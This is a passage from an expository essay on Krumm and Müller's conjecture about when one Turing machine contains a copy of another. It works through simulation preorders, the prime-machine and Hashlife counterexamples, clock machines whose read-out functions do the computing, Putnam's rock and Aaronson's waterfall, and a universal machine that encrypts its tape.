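where *px* is the description followed directly by the input. If *T* runs forever on *x*, *U* must run forever on *px*. The descriptions must form a prefix code, which means that no description is the beginning of another, so *U* can tell where *p* ends and *x* starts. As before, an algorithm must be able to recover *T*'s states and rules from *p*, and it must now also be possible to tell by an algorithm which strings are descriptions. Hennie's machine would need at least one extra routine to meet this definition, because it would have to decode the result and copy it to an output tape.

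### The simulation preorder

The definition of simulation generalises Observation 1. It depends on a set *S* of permitted read-out functions. Each of them takes a configuration and returns either another configuration or ∅, which means that no simulated configuration is ready. A machine *T′* simulates *T*, in symbols *T* ⪯ *T′*, if *S* contains a function φ such that for every input *x*, applying φ in turn to

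*C*(*T′*, *x*, 0), *C*(*T′*, *x*, 1), *C*(*T′*, *x*, 2), …

and deleting every ∅ gives exactly

*C*(*T*, *x*, 0), *C*(*T*, *x*, 1), *C*(*T*, *x*, 2), …

up to the point where *T* halts, if it does.

Under this definition, the machine that keeps a full count of the 1s still simulates the odd-even machine. φ returns ∅ while the counting machine is partway through updating a long total. Because φ takes a single configuration as input, that configuration must be enough to determine that the update is unfinished.

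Each configuration of *T′* yields at most one configuration of *T*, so a simulation still cannot take fewer steps than the original. But the definition does not require *T′* to produce the same output as *T*. A counting machine that never printed its answer would still simulate the odd-even machine. This makes no difference to the conjecture, because a universal machine gives the right outputs by definition.

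Krumm and Müller call ⪯ a preorder because it is reflexive and transitive. Every machine simulates itself because they put the function that changes nothing into *S*. If *T″* simulates *T′* and *T′* simulates *T*, then *T″* simulates *T*, because they require *S* to contain the composition of any two of its functions.

The second property matters for universal machines that work indirectly. *What can we learn from universal Turing machines?* (2021) explains that designers can make a universal machine smaller by having it simulate another kind of computation, which in turn simulates any Turing machine, rather than simulating Turing machines directly. An observer can then read the configuration in two stages, first from the small machine to the intermediate computation and then to the original Turing machine.

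Robin Milner's older notion of simulation is too strict for these machines, as it is for Hennie's. Krumm and Müller report that it matches single steps with single steps and also assigns each state of the original machine its own state in the simulating machine, an assignment that is natural for finite automata.

*Allocentric Navigation Is Computationally Universal* removes the limit on steps by using "macro-steps", but its definition is still restrictive because it maps in the opposite direction, from each configuration of the original machine to one configuration of the simulating machine. Suppose one machine alternates forever between two configurations, and a second machine does the same while also counting its steps. The second machine clearly contains a copy of the first. But its counter never returns to an earlier value, so no single configuration of the second machine can represent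 a configuration of the first each time it recurs. A read-out function φ avoids this problem because it can ignore the counter.

### The first attempt and the prime machines

With these definitions, the boldest form of the conjecture takes one line. Let *U*(*p* •) be the machine *U* with the description *p* in front of whatever input it receives. The first attempt states that for every universal machine *U*,

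*T* ⪯ *U*(*p* •) for every Turing machine *T*.

This is false, whatever functions *S* contains. Krumm and Müller's counterexample is a machine *T*₀ that takes an input of *n* digits, computes the 2ⁿth prime number on its work tape, and then halts without any output. For three digits it computes the 8th prime, which is 19, and for ten digits it computes the 1,024th, which is 8,161. Each further digit doubles the position of the prime.

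A designer can alter a textbook universal machine to check first whether *p* describes *T*₀. If so, the machine halts at once with no output, and otherwise it works as before. The altered machine is still universal, because *T*₀ also outputs nothing. But on long inputs it halts well before *T*₀ would. A simulation cannot take fewer steps than the original, so the altered machine does not simulate *T*₀.

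A single exception would be easy to set aside, so Krumm and Müller add machines *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on. These are identical to *T*₀ except for one, two, three or more extra states that they never enter. Each machine has a different description, and the altered universal machine can check for all of them, so the first attempt has infinitely many exceptions.

### The second attempt

In 2021, Krumm and Müller responded by weakening the requirement so that each universal machine had to simulate only "infinitely many" machines, which could differ from one universal machine to another. They chose this wording because they saw no easy way to define a "typical" Turing machine. But the prime machines also show how weak this requirement is, since one machine can be turned into infinitely many by adding states that it never uses. Krumm and Müller noticed this and went on to ask for a "sufficiently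 diverse" set.

The second attempt of 2023 fixes the set in advance. It states that there is a large class of machines such that for every universal machine *U*,

*T* ⪯ *U*(*p* •) for every *T* in the class.

The class still has no definition. Krumm and Müller describe it intuitively as containing all machines that do not operate in a trivial or extremely inefficient way on all inputs. This description is meant to exclude *T*₀ and similar machines.

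They also require an algorithm that takes the description *p* and returns a suitable read-out function for *T*, so that people can find the copy and not merely know that it exists. If *S* is flexible enough, a single read-out function can serve for all machines *T*, as φ does for Hennie's. It reads *p* from the start of *U*'s input tape and applies the function for that machine. This works at every step because the input tape is read-only, so *p* is never erased.

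### Different programs for the same function

Some further consequences of the second attempt follow from the definitions but are not among Krumm and Müller's results. These consequences are a formal version of the special instruction that made the odd-even machine a poor candidate for computational sourcehood.

Suppose that *T* belongs to the class, and let *R* be any other program that gives the same outputs as *T* on all inputs.

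1. Take a universal machine *U* and alter it so that, when it reads the description *p* of *T*, it runs *R* on the rest of the input. On all other descriptions it works as before.
2. The altered machine is still universal, because *R* gives the outputs that *T* would give.
3. If the second attempt is true, the altered machine simulates *T* whenever it receives *p*.
4. But all it does in that case is recognise *p* and run *R*. The run of *R* must therefore contain an image of every configuration of *T*, in order.

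So if a machine *T* belongs to the class, *every* program with the same outputs must simulate it. Recognising *p* takes a fixed number of steps, and a simulation cannot take fewer steps than the original. *T* must therefore be the fastest program for its outputs, to within a constant, on every input on which it halts.

No interesting machine can satisfy this requirement. For any input on which *T* halts, let *R* be a program that stores the answer for that input in its rules and otherwise works like *T*. On that input, *R* only has to read the digits and write the answer, so *T* must finish in about the same time. The class can therefore contain only machines that, whenever they halt, do so within a constant of the time it takes to read the input and write the output. A step-by-step model of John's brain through a night and a morning would certainly take longer.

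The problem arises because the informal conjecture of 2023 requires copies on *most* inputs, while the formal one, through the definition of ⪯, requires them on every input. If the definition said "most" instead of "every", a single stored answer would no longer cause the problem, although "most" would still need a definition. The same-function argument would still apply in a weaker form, in which every program with *T*'s outputs must simulate *T* on most inputs.

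Sorting shows how much this still excludes. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort divides the list in half, sorts each half by the same method and merges the results. They rearrange the list 4321 as follows, where the second row shows the list after each completed merge.

| Method | Successive arrangements |
|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 4321, 3421, 3241, 3214, 2314, 2134, 1234 |
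| Merge sort | 4321, 3421, 3412, 1234 |

Merge sort never holds the arrangement 3241. A read-out function could supply it only by doing some bubble sorting itself, and whether to permit such functions is a separate problem. If we do not permit them, merge sort does not simulate bubble sort, so bubble sort is not in the class. By the same reasoning, merge sort is not in the class, because it holds 3412 and bubble sort never does.

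Speed can also exclude bubble sort. On a list of 1,000 items, the simplest bubble sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 10,000. Merge sort therefore takes fewer steps on long lists if the machine has enough work tapes, which is enough to exclude bubble sort whatever *S* contains. With a single work tape, the head may have to travel so far during each merge that merge sort loses this advantage, and we can then only compare arrangements.

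Krumm and Müller's intuitive description of the class is therefore too broad. Merge sort is neither trivial nor extremely inefficient, yet it cannot belong, because there is another good method for sorting. The class could still be large, since there are infinitely many functions and the argument leaves open how many of them have essentially only one method. But it cannot contain two programs for the same function unless each simulates the other on most inputs.

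Whether John passes the test can therefore depend on how he is described. Suppose a model of his neurons produces the same breakfast choices as a model of every particle in his head. The particle model then fails the test, because the neuron model produces those choices without most of the detail. The neuron model may still qualify if the particle model contains an image of it. This agrees with Krumm and Müller's premise that John is the collection of functionally relevant structures in his brain, but a wrong guess about which structures are relevant could make John fail the test.

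### Programs that skip steps

Some functions have a second method that is far from obvious. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) discusses Rule 102, another of Wolfram's elementary cellular automata. The rule adds the old cell in the same position to its right-hand neighbour, and the new cell is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even.

After two steps of Rule 102, a cell's value is the sum of its original value, twice its neighbour's and that of the cell beyond. The neighbour cancels because twice anything is even, so two steps amount to adding the cell two places away. Similarly, four steps amount to adding the cell four places away, and 2ⁿ steps to adding the cell 2ⁿ places away. Finding one cell after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 additions if a program follows the rule step by step, but only one with the shortcut. The shortcut for Rule 158 depended on starting from a single 1, but this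 one works for any starting row. The program that follows Rule 102 step by step is therefore not in the class, at least if the number of steps is always a power of two.

Hashlife is a harder case, because it skips steps in the Game of Life, a system that can carry out any computation. The mathematician John Horton Conway devised the game in 1970. It consists of an infinite grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives to the next generation if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. People have built Life patterns that work as universal Turing machines.

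The programmer Bill Gosper invented Hashlife in the early 1980s. A cell can affect only its immediate neighbours within one generation, so the contents of an 8 × 8 block determine its central 4 × 4 block two generations later, regardless of what lies outside. Hashlife computes this result once, stores it, and looks it up whenever the same 8 × 8 block appears again, anywhere on the grid and at any time. As Sunehag puts it, the stored results replace step-by-step simulation. Doubling the side of the block doubles how far ahead Hashlife can look up the centre, so a 16 × 16 block gives its centre four generations later.

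A "blinker" is a row of three live cells that switches between horizontal and vertical every generation. Because there are only a few different blocks of each size to work out, Hashlife can reach generation 2³⁰ (over a billion) in far fewer than a billion steps, by doubling the jump about thirty times. Such a run has too few configurations for any read-out function to extract a billion generations from them. On this input, Hashlife therefore reproduces the ordinary Life program's output without simulating the program.

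The result is less clear for patterns with many blocks that Hashlife has not processed before. It has to build the future of each of these blocks from smaller blocks, down to single generations. Even then, different parts of the grid may reach a given generation at different times, so the machine may never hold the whole of that generation at once. Whether it simulates Life on such inputs depends on how much a read-out function is allowed to piece together. It is also uncertain whether such inputs make up "most" inputs, because many apparently random patterns in Life eventually settle into simple still or repeating shapes, which are ideal for Hashlife.

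A designer could also use Hashlife to make a universal Turing machine. Given *p* and *x*, the machine would lay out a Life pattern in which *T* runs on *x*, advance the pattern in jumps, check after each jump whether *T* had halted, and translate the result into an output. Suppose *T* has to move its head across the same long row of 1s many times. If the pattern's layout fits Hashlife's blocks, the machine could compute the crossing once and jump over it after that. The steps of *T* that it jumped over would have no image in the later part of the run.

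This is a more serious difficulty for the conjecture than the prime machines, because this universal machine would find the repetitions in any machine that had them, without special instructions for any particular *T*. A machine built on Hashlife would be a step towards the kind of universal machine that Krumm and Müller found so hard to imagine. They could answer that repeating identical work is an obvious inefficiency of the kind for which they allowed exceptions. That answer is reasonable, but it excludes every machine that repeats itself a great deal on most inputs. The conjecture would then cover only machines whose work is mostly new at each stage.

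Hashlife also raises a doubt about the definition itself, because it has to work out each result before it can store and reuse it. Sunehag treats the work a stored result saves and the work of producing it as separate quantities, and the definition of ⪯ counts only images that appear in the right order within the run. Suppose the computer in the safe works through John's memory of his wife once, and looks up the result when the same stretch of brain activity occurs again an hour later. By the definition, it has failed to simulate John, although it could not have reached the omelette without going through the memory at least once. A definition that counted the earlier copy would be a better test of whether his thoughts were dispensable.

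## Checking that the read-out does not do the computing

The definition of simulation places a few basic requirements on the set *S* of permitted read-out functions but otherwise leaves it open. Krumm and Müller examine three choices of *S*. Under the strictest, there are almost no copies anywhere, while under the other two, even a machine that only counts contains copies.

### The identity and the clock

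The smallest possible *S* contains only the identity, which returns each configuration unchanged. Lemma 2 describes the result:

*T* ⪯ *T′* if and only if *C*(*T*, *x*, *t*) = *C*(*T′*, *x*, *t*) for all *x* and *t*.

A machine then simulates only machines that match it in every step. A textbook universal machine fails before its first step, because its input tape holds *px* where *T*'s holds *x*. The prime machines from the previous section differ in their number of states, which is part of a configuration as Krumm and Müller define it, so strictly they are not identical to one another, although Krumm and Müller say they still count as identical. In any case, *S* must contain at least the decodings that textbook universal machines need.

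At the other extreme, *S* contains every computable function that always returns something and maps ∅ to ∅. To show what goes wrong, Krumm and Müller define a clock machine, which ignores its input and counts its steps on its work tape forever. By Lemma 3, a clock machine simulates every Turing machine *T* with this choice of *S*.

The proof constructs the read-out function. The input *x* is still on the clock's input tape, and the number of steps *t* is on its work tape. The read-out takes both, runs *T* on *x* for *t* steps and returns the configuration it reaches. If *T* halts before step *t*, the read-out returns ∅. As the clock ticks, the read-out delivers every configuration of *T* once and in the right order, which is all the definition requires.

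A clock is clearly not a reproduction of *T*, since it never halts and has no output, but the same trick works for machines that give the right outputs. Suppose a universal machine *V* reproduces other machines without copying them step by step. A designer can build a machine *U* that runs *V* on the even cells of its work tape and counts *V*'s steps on the odd cells. *U* has the same outputs as *V* and copies *T* no more than *V* does, but a read-out can itself run *T* using *p*, *x* and the count from *U*'s tapes.

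Krumm and Müller conclude that *U* formally simulates every *T*, which is slightly too strong. The count stops when *V* halts, so it reaches the end of *T*'s run only if *V* takes at least as many steps as *T*. A universal machine that recognises the prime machines and halts at once would still fail to simulate them, even with a counter. Adding a counter can therefore make a slow alternative method pass as a simulation, but not a shortcut. This is still a problem, because computational sourcehood, unlike computational irreducibility, is supposed to exclude slow alternatives.

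Some machines do not need an extra counter. The machine that applies the odd-even rule from right to left first runs to the end of its input, and its head position during that pass equals the number of steps it has taken. A read-out can apply the odd-even rule to that many digits and return the result. If any computable function is allowed as a read-out, the right-to-left machine therefore simulates the odd-even machine, although its own state never records what the odd-even machine's state would be.

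### A fast read-out can still cheat

Running a whole computation is not a simple way to read a tape, so a natural response is to allow only fast read-outs. Krumm and Müller consider functions that run in linear time, where the number of steps is at most proportional to the size of the configuration. They measure this size as the total length of the written parts of the tapes. Reading the configuration takes about this long, so the limit probably could not be much lower. Lemma 4 states that a clock machine simulates every *T* even under this limit.

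The clock in this construction writes a 1 in a new cell at every step. On the input 1011, its work tape holds 11111 after five steps. The read-out is itself a Turing machine. It receives copies of the clock's tapes and has a blank set of tapes for its answer. To read the odd-even machine off the clock, it does the following:

1. It copies 1011 onto the new input tape, sets the simulated state to "even" and places a head on the last 1 of the clock's work tape.
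2. It applies one rule of the odd-even machine to the new tapes, then moves the head on the clock's tape one cell to the left.
3. It repeats the second instruction until that head reaches a blank cell, then writes down the simulated state and stops.

| 1s left on the clock's tape | Simulated state | Simulated output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | even | blank |
| 4 | odd | blank |
| 3 | odd | blank |
| 2 | even | blank |
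| 1 | odd | blank |
| 0 | stopped | 1 |

The last row is the correct configuration of the odd-even machine after five steps. The read-out did all the computing, but it needed few steps. It copied four digits and applied five rules, and the clock's configuration contains nine symbols. For an input of ℓ digits and *t* steps, the configuration contains ℓ + *t* symbols and the read-out needs a number of steps proportional to ℓ + *t*. Each tick of the clock adds a symbol, which allows the read-out the one extra step it needs to run *T* one step further.

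Krumm and Müller do not say what the read-out should return once *T* has halted and the clock keeps ticking. The read-out can leave an invalid state description on its tape, which by their convention counts as ∅. Their lemma also requires a clock that leaves a mark for every step, although they state it for "any" clock machine. A clock that counts in binary has only 20 digits on its tape after a million ticks. If *T* has filled a million cells by then, a read-out limited to time proportional to the combined length of those digits and the input cannot write out *T*'s configuration. The lemma holds for the clocks they describe, and one such clock is enough to make the definition empty.

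### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers of mind had already found this problem in physical objects. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and no tape. Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind means running the right computation. If he is right and a rock runs every computation, the theory implies that the rock has a mind.

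Chalmers (1996) details the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* with the example of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks constantly affects it. The states it passes through in the first minute form group *s*₁, those in the second minute form *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇. If "A" means that the rock is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and "B" means that it is in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆, then the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. With other labels, the rock would match the run of any other automaton without input.

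John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990, in less detail. He claimed that his wall runs the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation, and that what an object computes therefore depends on the observer.

The rock corresponds to the clock machine. Putnam's argument uses only the fact that the rock never repeats a state. The labels supply the rest, and the computing took place when someone worked out which label each minute should have. Putnam needs labels for only seven minutes, so he can list them. A read-out function for a Turing machine has to cover every input and runs of any length, which no finite list can do, so it has to contain a procedure. This makes it easier to detect that the read-out is doing the computing than it is with the rock.

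Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only a trace, the sequence of states in one run. To implement an automaton, a system must behave correctly whenever it is in a state that stands for A, however it got there. The rock fails this condition. A gust of wind at 12:03 could have sent it into a state with no label. Also, if the automaton has other states C and D that do not occur in this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to the rule that D follows C.

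Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton. Chalmers can accept this, since he denies only that a trace is enough. The definition of ⪯ also requires more than a single trace, because one read-out has to work for every input.

But Chalmers then shows that his own conditions are easy to meet. Suppose that an object contains a clock, which runs through its states reliably whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Let dial setting 1 stand for the run that actually occurs. If one of the automaton's states does not occur in that run, let setting 2 stand for a run that starts in that state, and add settings in this way until every state occurs in some run. The object then meets all the conditions, including those about what would have happened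 otherwise. So every object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. He takes this to show that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because their states follow one another without branching.

Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. Chalmers shows that an object with the right outputs for every input implements the automaton if it also has a dial and an "input memory" that records all inputs so far. For example, suppose a device that outputs 0 for every number has a dial and an input memory. By this standard, it implements an automaton that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. He adds that two people who behave alike would implement the same automaton if each carried a video camera and a dial.

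### Which repairs work for Turing machines

The clock machine has an input memory from the start, because the input tape is read-only. Requiring the right behaviour on other inputs therefore doesn't exclude it.

The definition could also require the right behaviour from configurations that never occur. On the input 1011, the odd-even machine is never in the state "odd" at the first digit, so nothing in the clock represents this configuration. But a designer can add a dial, a second number on the work tape that sets where the read-out starts. With the dial set to "odd, first digit" and the clock at 1, the read-out returns "even, second digit", which is correct. The dial can cover all of a Turing machine's infinitely many configurations, because an endless tape has room for infinitely many settings. The clock with a dial therefore passes this test as well. The condition about gusts of wind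 rules nothing out here, since an abstract machine has no surroundings.

Chalmers's last repair works better. He replaces the single state of an automaton with a list of components, as in a row of cells, and requires each component to correspond to a separate region of the object. The object must make the correct transition from every combination of values the components can have. He notes that Turing machines fit this scheme, and a natural way to fit them is to treat each cell of the tape as a component. The clock then fails, even with a dial, because no part of its tape stands for *T*'s third cell, and nobody can change the clock's value for that cell without changing the setting for the whole configuration.

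Hennie's universal machine also fails the condition if we take it literally. Its code for the symbol 1 is longer than its code for 0, so whenever *T* replaces a 0 with a 1, the codes for all later cells shift. The third cell is always represented by the third group of 1s, but it has no fixed region of its own. Chalmers noticed a similar difficulty with computers that move data around in memory and keep track of it with pointers. One solution he suggests is that the object implements a more complicated automaton with fixed regions, and a purely mathematical relation connects that automaton to the original. This may work for physical objects, but for Turing machines the mathematical relation is another read-out function, and we still have to decide which read-out functions to permit.

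Chalmers also found a false implementation that meets even the condition on components. Each component keeps a record of the input and of every component's state at the previous step. Any component then determines everything that came before, so one can label its states as one likes. With three components, each record triples in length at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and the object would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers can therefore dismiss the case for practical purposes, although he thinks a better definition would rule it out by requiring the right kind of causal mechanism. A Turing machine has an endless tape, and Krumm and Müller deliberately place no limit on how long a reproduction may take, so size alone does not rule out the case for them.

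### The waterfall and the cost of translation

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, answers Putnam and Searle by asking what it would take to *use* such an object. His example is a waterfall instead of a rock. The laws of physics turn each initial state of the waterfall into a different final state. If we number *n* initial states from 1 to *n*, we can number their final states in any order, so the waterfall appears to compute any rearrangement of the numbers. With suitable labels, one such rearrangement represents a chess-playing program.

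To get a chess move from the waterfall, a player would need one procedure to translate the position on the board into an initial state of the waterfall and another to translate the final state into a move. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that these procedures would have to solve the chess problem themselves. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar amounts of time and memory. If he is right, it is an objective fact that the waterfall has nothing to do with chess. He has not proved the conjecture, and it assumes that nobody has built the solutions into the way the waterfall's states are written down.

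Lemma 4 shows that a translation can be fast without being acceptable. Its read-out takes linear time, which is about as fast as a read-out can be, yet it lets us interpret a clock as running any Turing machine. An absolute limit on the read-out's time is therefore not a good test. Aaronson's conjecture instead compares the resources a program needs with and without access to the process, and Lemma 4 doesn't undermine that comparison. A program that receives only *x* and *t* can run *T* for *t* steps and get the same configuration in about the same time, so the clock is as dispensable as the waterfall.

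Aaronson draws the same lesson from computer scientists' attempts to define the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem counts as hardest if a program with access to its answers could solve every other problem in P. The program needs a tighter limit than polynomial time, because otherwise it could ignore the answers and solve the other problem by itself, which would make every problem in P one of the hardest. One standard remedy is to allow the program only logarithmic memory, about log *n* bits for an input of *n* symbols. Most researchers believe that this is too little to solve every problem in P, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson concludes that two computations are equivalent in a meaningful sense only if a program too weak to solve either problem can translate between them. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023)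 adopts the same criterion.

Neither Aaronson nor Krumm and Müller consider whether read-out functions should also be limited to logarithmic memory, but the answer follows from their definitions. A read-out with this limit can still decode Hennie's tape, mostly by counting groups of 1s. If it could also run every *T* from a clock with one mark per step, logarithmic memory would be enough to solve every problem in P. So under this limit, this clock probably can't simulate some machines, though it can still simulate the odd-even machine, which needs almost no memory.

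A clock that doubles its row of marks at each tick gets around the limit. It has 32 marks after five ticks and 2ᵗ after *t* ticks. The logarithm of 2ᵗ is *t*, so the read-out now has enough memory for everything that *T* can write in *t* steps, and it can run *T* itself. The same method gets around any fixed limit on time or memory that grows with the size of the configuration, because a designer can always add more marks. The problems in P don't raise this difficulty, because a program with limited resources can only produce questions of limited length. Limiting the size of the simulating machine's configurations would block the doubling clock, but it could also exclude genuine simulators, such as one that simulates *T* and keeps a record of every earlier configuration.

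Zwirn and Delahaye's definition of computational irreducibility contains a better kind of limit. Krumm and Müller regard it as similar to their own time bound and conclude from the clock that computational sourcehood needs a different strategy. But Zwirn's revised limit depends on the *average* time to compute one value, not on the size of the configuration. To recover the thousandth row of Rule 30 from a clock, the recovery step would have to compute every earlier row, which takes about a thousand times the average, so the clock fails. The limit suits cellular automata, where each row takes roughly as long to compute as to write out, but not Turing machines, where a single step changes very little and reading out the configuration can mean copying a very long tape.

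### Replacing the simulator with a counter

To test for a sham copy, one can keep the read-out unchanged and replace the supposed simulator with a machine that only stores the input and counts steps. If the read-out works equally well, the simulator contributed only the number of steps, and the read-out did the computing. Researchers who use probes to look for computations inside neural networks similarly worry that a probe that is too powerful may do the computing itself.

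The machine that keeps a full count of the 1s passes the test. Its read-out replaces each total with "even" or "odd". If a step counter supplies 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 instead, the same read-out gives even, odd, even, odd, even. For the input 1011, this sequence is wrong from the third entry on, so the read-out depends on something the machine has worked out. The right-to-left machine fails the test because its read-out uses only the input and the head position, which a step counter can also supply.

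The test must leave the read-out unchanged, because comparing computing times, as Aaronson does, can make a genuine copy look unnecessary. Suppose *T* writes a symbol in a new cell at every step. Decoding Hennie's tape after *t* steps then takes time roughly proportional to *t*, and so does running *T* from the beginning. By that measure, Hennie's machine saves the observer no time. But its read-out only decodes symbols and does not apply any of *T*'s rules, so it would return nothing useful from a counter, even one that carries the markers A, B and C that the read-out uses.

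The test applies to a read-out, not to a whole machine. Adding a counter to Hennie's machine makes a sham read-out possible, but the genuine read-out still works and is enough to show that the machine contains a copy.

A read-out may also do only part of the computing. The shortcut for Rule 102 lets a machine jump 1,024 rows at a time. Suppose the machine counts to 1,023 after each jump before jumping again, while the read-out fills in the skipped rows from the last row the machine computed. This read-out passes the test for the run as a whole, because a bare counter would not supply the rows the read-out starts from, yet it computes 1,023 of every 1,024 rows itself. Detecting this requires applying the test to each stretch between jumps, where the machine only counts.

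## Encrypted copies and what a faithful map must preserve

With the clock machine, a read-out finds a copy where there is none. A machine can also contain a genuine copy that no simple read-out can find. Krumm and Müller sketch such a machine, which led them to give up on simple read-outs and consider instead what a read-out preserves.

### A universal machine that encrypts its work

The construction starts from a textbook universal machine *U*, which simulates every Turing machine *T* step by step. The modified machine *U′* has the same outputs and also follows *T* step by step, but it encrypts all of *T*'s simulated work tape except the symbol under the head.

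The key is a fixed sequence of bits *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, one for each cell. (Cells to the left of cell 0 share the key bits of their counterparts on the right.) A key bit of 0 leaves the symbol alone and a key bit of 1 flips it, an operation written ⊕. Applying the same key bit again restores the original. If the tape holds 1011 and the key begins 0110, the encrypted tape is

1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101.

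For each step of *T*, *U′* does the following:

1. It reads the symbol under the simulated head, which is not encrypted, and looks up *T*'s rule to find the new symbol and the direction of the move.
2. It computes the key bits for the current cell and for the cell that the head will enter next.
3. It encrypts the new symbol and stores it, then decrypts the symbol in the next cell. Blank cells stay blank.
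4. It erases everything left over from computing the key bits.

Suppose that *T* is at the right-hand end of 1011, replaces the last 1 with a 0 and moves left, then leaves the next 1 as it is and moves left again. Counting cells from 0, this gives:

| Steps of *T* | *T*'s work tape | Cell under the head | Key bit for that cell | What *U′* stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1011 | 3 | 0 | 1101 |
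| 1 | 1010 | 2 | 1 | 1110 |
| 2 | 1010 | 1 | 1 | 1000 |

*U′* contains the program that computes the key, so anyone with enough time can decrypt the tape. The encryption relies on how long the key takes to compute. Krumm and Müller take the key from a yes-or-no problem that a machine can solve in about 2²ⁿ steps but not in about 2ⁿ. The time hierarchy theorems of complexity theory guarantee that such problems exist. For cell 50, 2²ⁿ is already about 10³⁰ steps. This makes *U′* extremely slow, but its speed doesn't matter for computational sourcehood.

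### Three assumptions

If the second attempt at the conjecture is true, *S* must contain a read-out that recovers *T*'s configurations from *U′* for every *T* in the class. Krumm and Müller argue that such a read-out would have to break the encryption. They consider a formal proof "very cumbersome" and give an informal argument with three assumptions:

1. The read-out waits for *U′*. For at least one input and many values of *t*, it returns *T*'s configuration after *t* steps only when *U′* has finished simulating step *t*, and before *U′* has finished the next one.
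2. Nothing else on *U′*'s tapes helps. Finding *T*'s configuration is essentially as hard as finding it from a version in which at most two work-tape bits are unencrypted. (There can be two because *U′* briefly holds both the old and the new cell in the clear.)
3. There is no way around the encryption. *T* writes many bits on its work tape, and for many inputs and steps one can essentially find them only by decrypting them.

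The first assumption excludes read-outs that run *T* ahead of *U′*, as a read-out for the clock could. The third excludes processes with predictable tapes. If *T* is itself a clock that writes only 1s, a read-out can count the non-blank cells and put a 1 in each. A read-out could also run *T* from its input until the state, head positions and output matched the unencrypted ones on *U′*. This would not work for Krumm and Müller's example, a machine that counts in binary for a long time, because many of its configurations differ only in their work-tape bits.

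This result is Observation 2. If the argument can be made rigorous, the second attempt can be correct only if *S* contains maps that are "intuitively extremely complex". A single *T* in the class that satisfies all three assumptions would be enough.

A rigorous version would need exact meanings for "many" and "essentially", and a key that is hard to compute at nearly every position. The hierarchy theorems show only that no program can compute *all* the key bits quickly, which would still be true if only a few of them were hard and the rest were 0. Most of the tape would then be unencrypted.

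The second assumption also has a gap that Krumm and Müller do not discuss. While *U′* computes the key bit for a distant cell, its intermediate results may fill a very long stretch of tape. A read-out that may take time proportional to the size of the configuration could then have enough time to compute all the key bits up to that cell, simply because the intermediate results are long. This problem does not arise when the head is near cell 0, where the key bits take little computation, so the argument needs a *T* that stores a lot of information far from where it is working.

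Finally, *T* has to belong to the class. The binary counter probably does not, because a universal machine could skip a long count that contributes nothing to the output. Nobody has yet shown that any particular machine belongs. It may well be possible to close these gaps, but until someone does, Observation 2 is a strong reason to expect trouble, not a theorem.

### Why no time limit is enough

Read-outs that take time proportional to the size of a configuration can already run any *T* from a clock, so excluding the clock requires a tighter limit on read-out time. Decrypting *U′*'s tape requires a far looser limit, which cannot exclude the clock because it only adds read-outs to *S*. A designer can also choose a harder key, so no one limit would cover every encrypting machine.

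A time limit counts all computation, whether or not it is *T*'s. The decrypting read-out does a lot of computation but never applies any of *T*'s rules. The replacement test from the previous section distinguishes it from the clock's cheating read-out, because a bare step counter gives it nothing to decrypt. However, that test applies to one read-out at a time and doesn't determine which read-outs belong in *S*.

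### Maps that keep neighbours together

Krumm and Müller therefore describe the fault in the clock's read-out differently. Their third and final attempt at the conjecture keeps the formula of the second but takes *S* to be "a natural set of structure-preserving maps". A read-out φ is structure-preserving if, whenever it takes a configuration *c*ᵤ of *U* to a configuration *c* of *T*, then for every configuration *c′* close to *c*, *U* has a configuration close to *c*ᵤ that φ takes to *c′*. The read-out can be arbitrarily hard to compute.

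The idea comes from textbook machines. To change one symbol on *T*'s tape, one has to change only the few symbols on *U*'s tape that represent it. Krumm and Müller use a counting argument to show that the clock is different:

1. Let *T* be a universal machine. Among its inputs of *n* digits, choose one, *x*ₙ, for which *T* halts with the longest output. Call the length of this output *N*ₙ. It grows faster than any computable function of *n*, for reasons connected with the halting problem.
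2. Let *c*ₙ be the configuration in which *T* halts. Flipping one digit of the output gives a configuration at distance 1 from *c*ₙ, and there are *N*ₙ ways to do this.
3. The clock represents *c*ₙ by the input *x*ₙ and a number of ticks. The distance between two clock configurations is the number of digits in which their inputs differ where they overlap, plus the difference in the lengths of the inputs, plus the difference in ticks.
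4. Within distance *k* of the clock's configuration, there are at most 2*k* + 1 possible numbers of ticks and fewer than 2ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁺¹ possible inputs. For *k* of at least 2, this makes fewer than 2ⁿ⁺³ᵏ configurations.
5. If *N*ₙ is at least that large, there are too few clock configurations to represent all the neighbours of *c*ₙ. At least one neighbour has no representative within distance *k*.

Suppose some ten-digit input made *T* write 2³¹⁰ digits. Fewer than 2³¹⁰ clock configurations lie within a distance of *k* = 100, so some change of a single digit would require a change of more than 100 in the clock. Because *N*ₙ grows so fast, the distance *k* soon exceeds any limit set for "close".

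### Which configurations count

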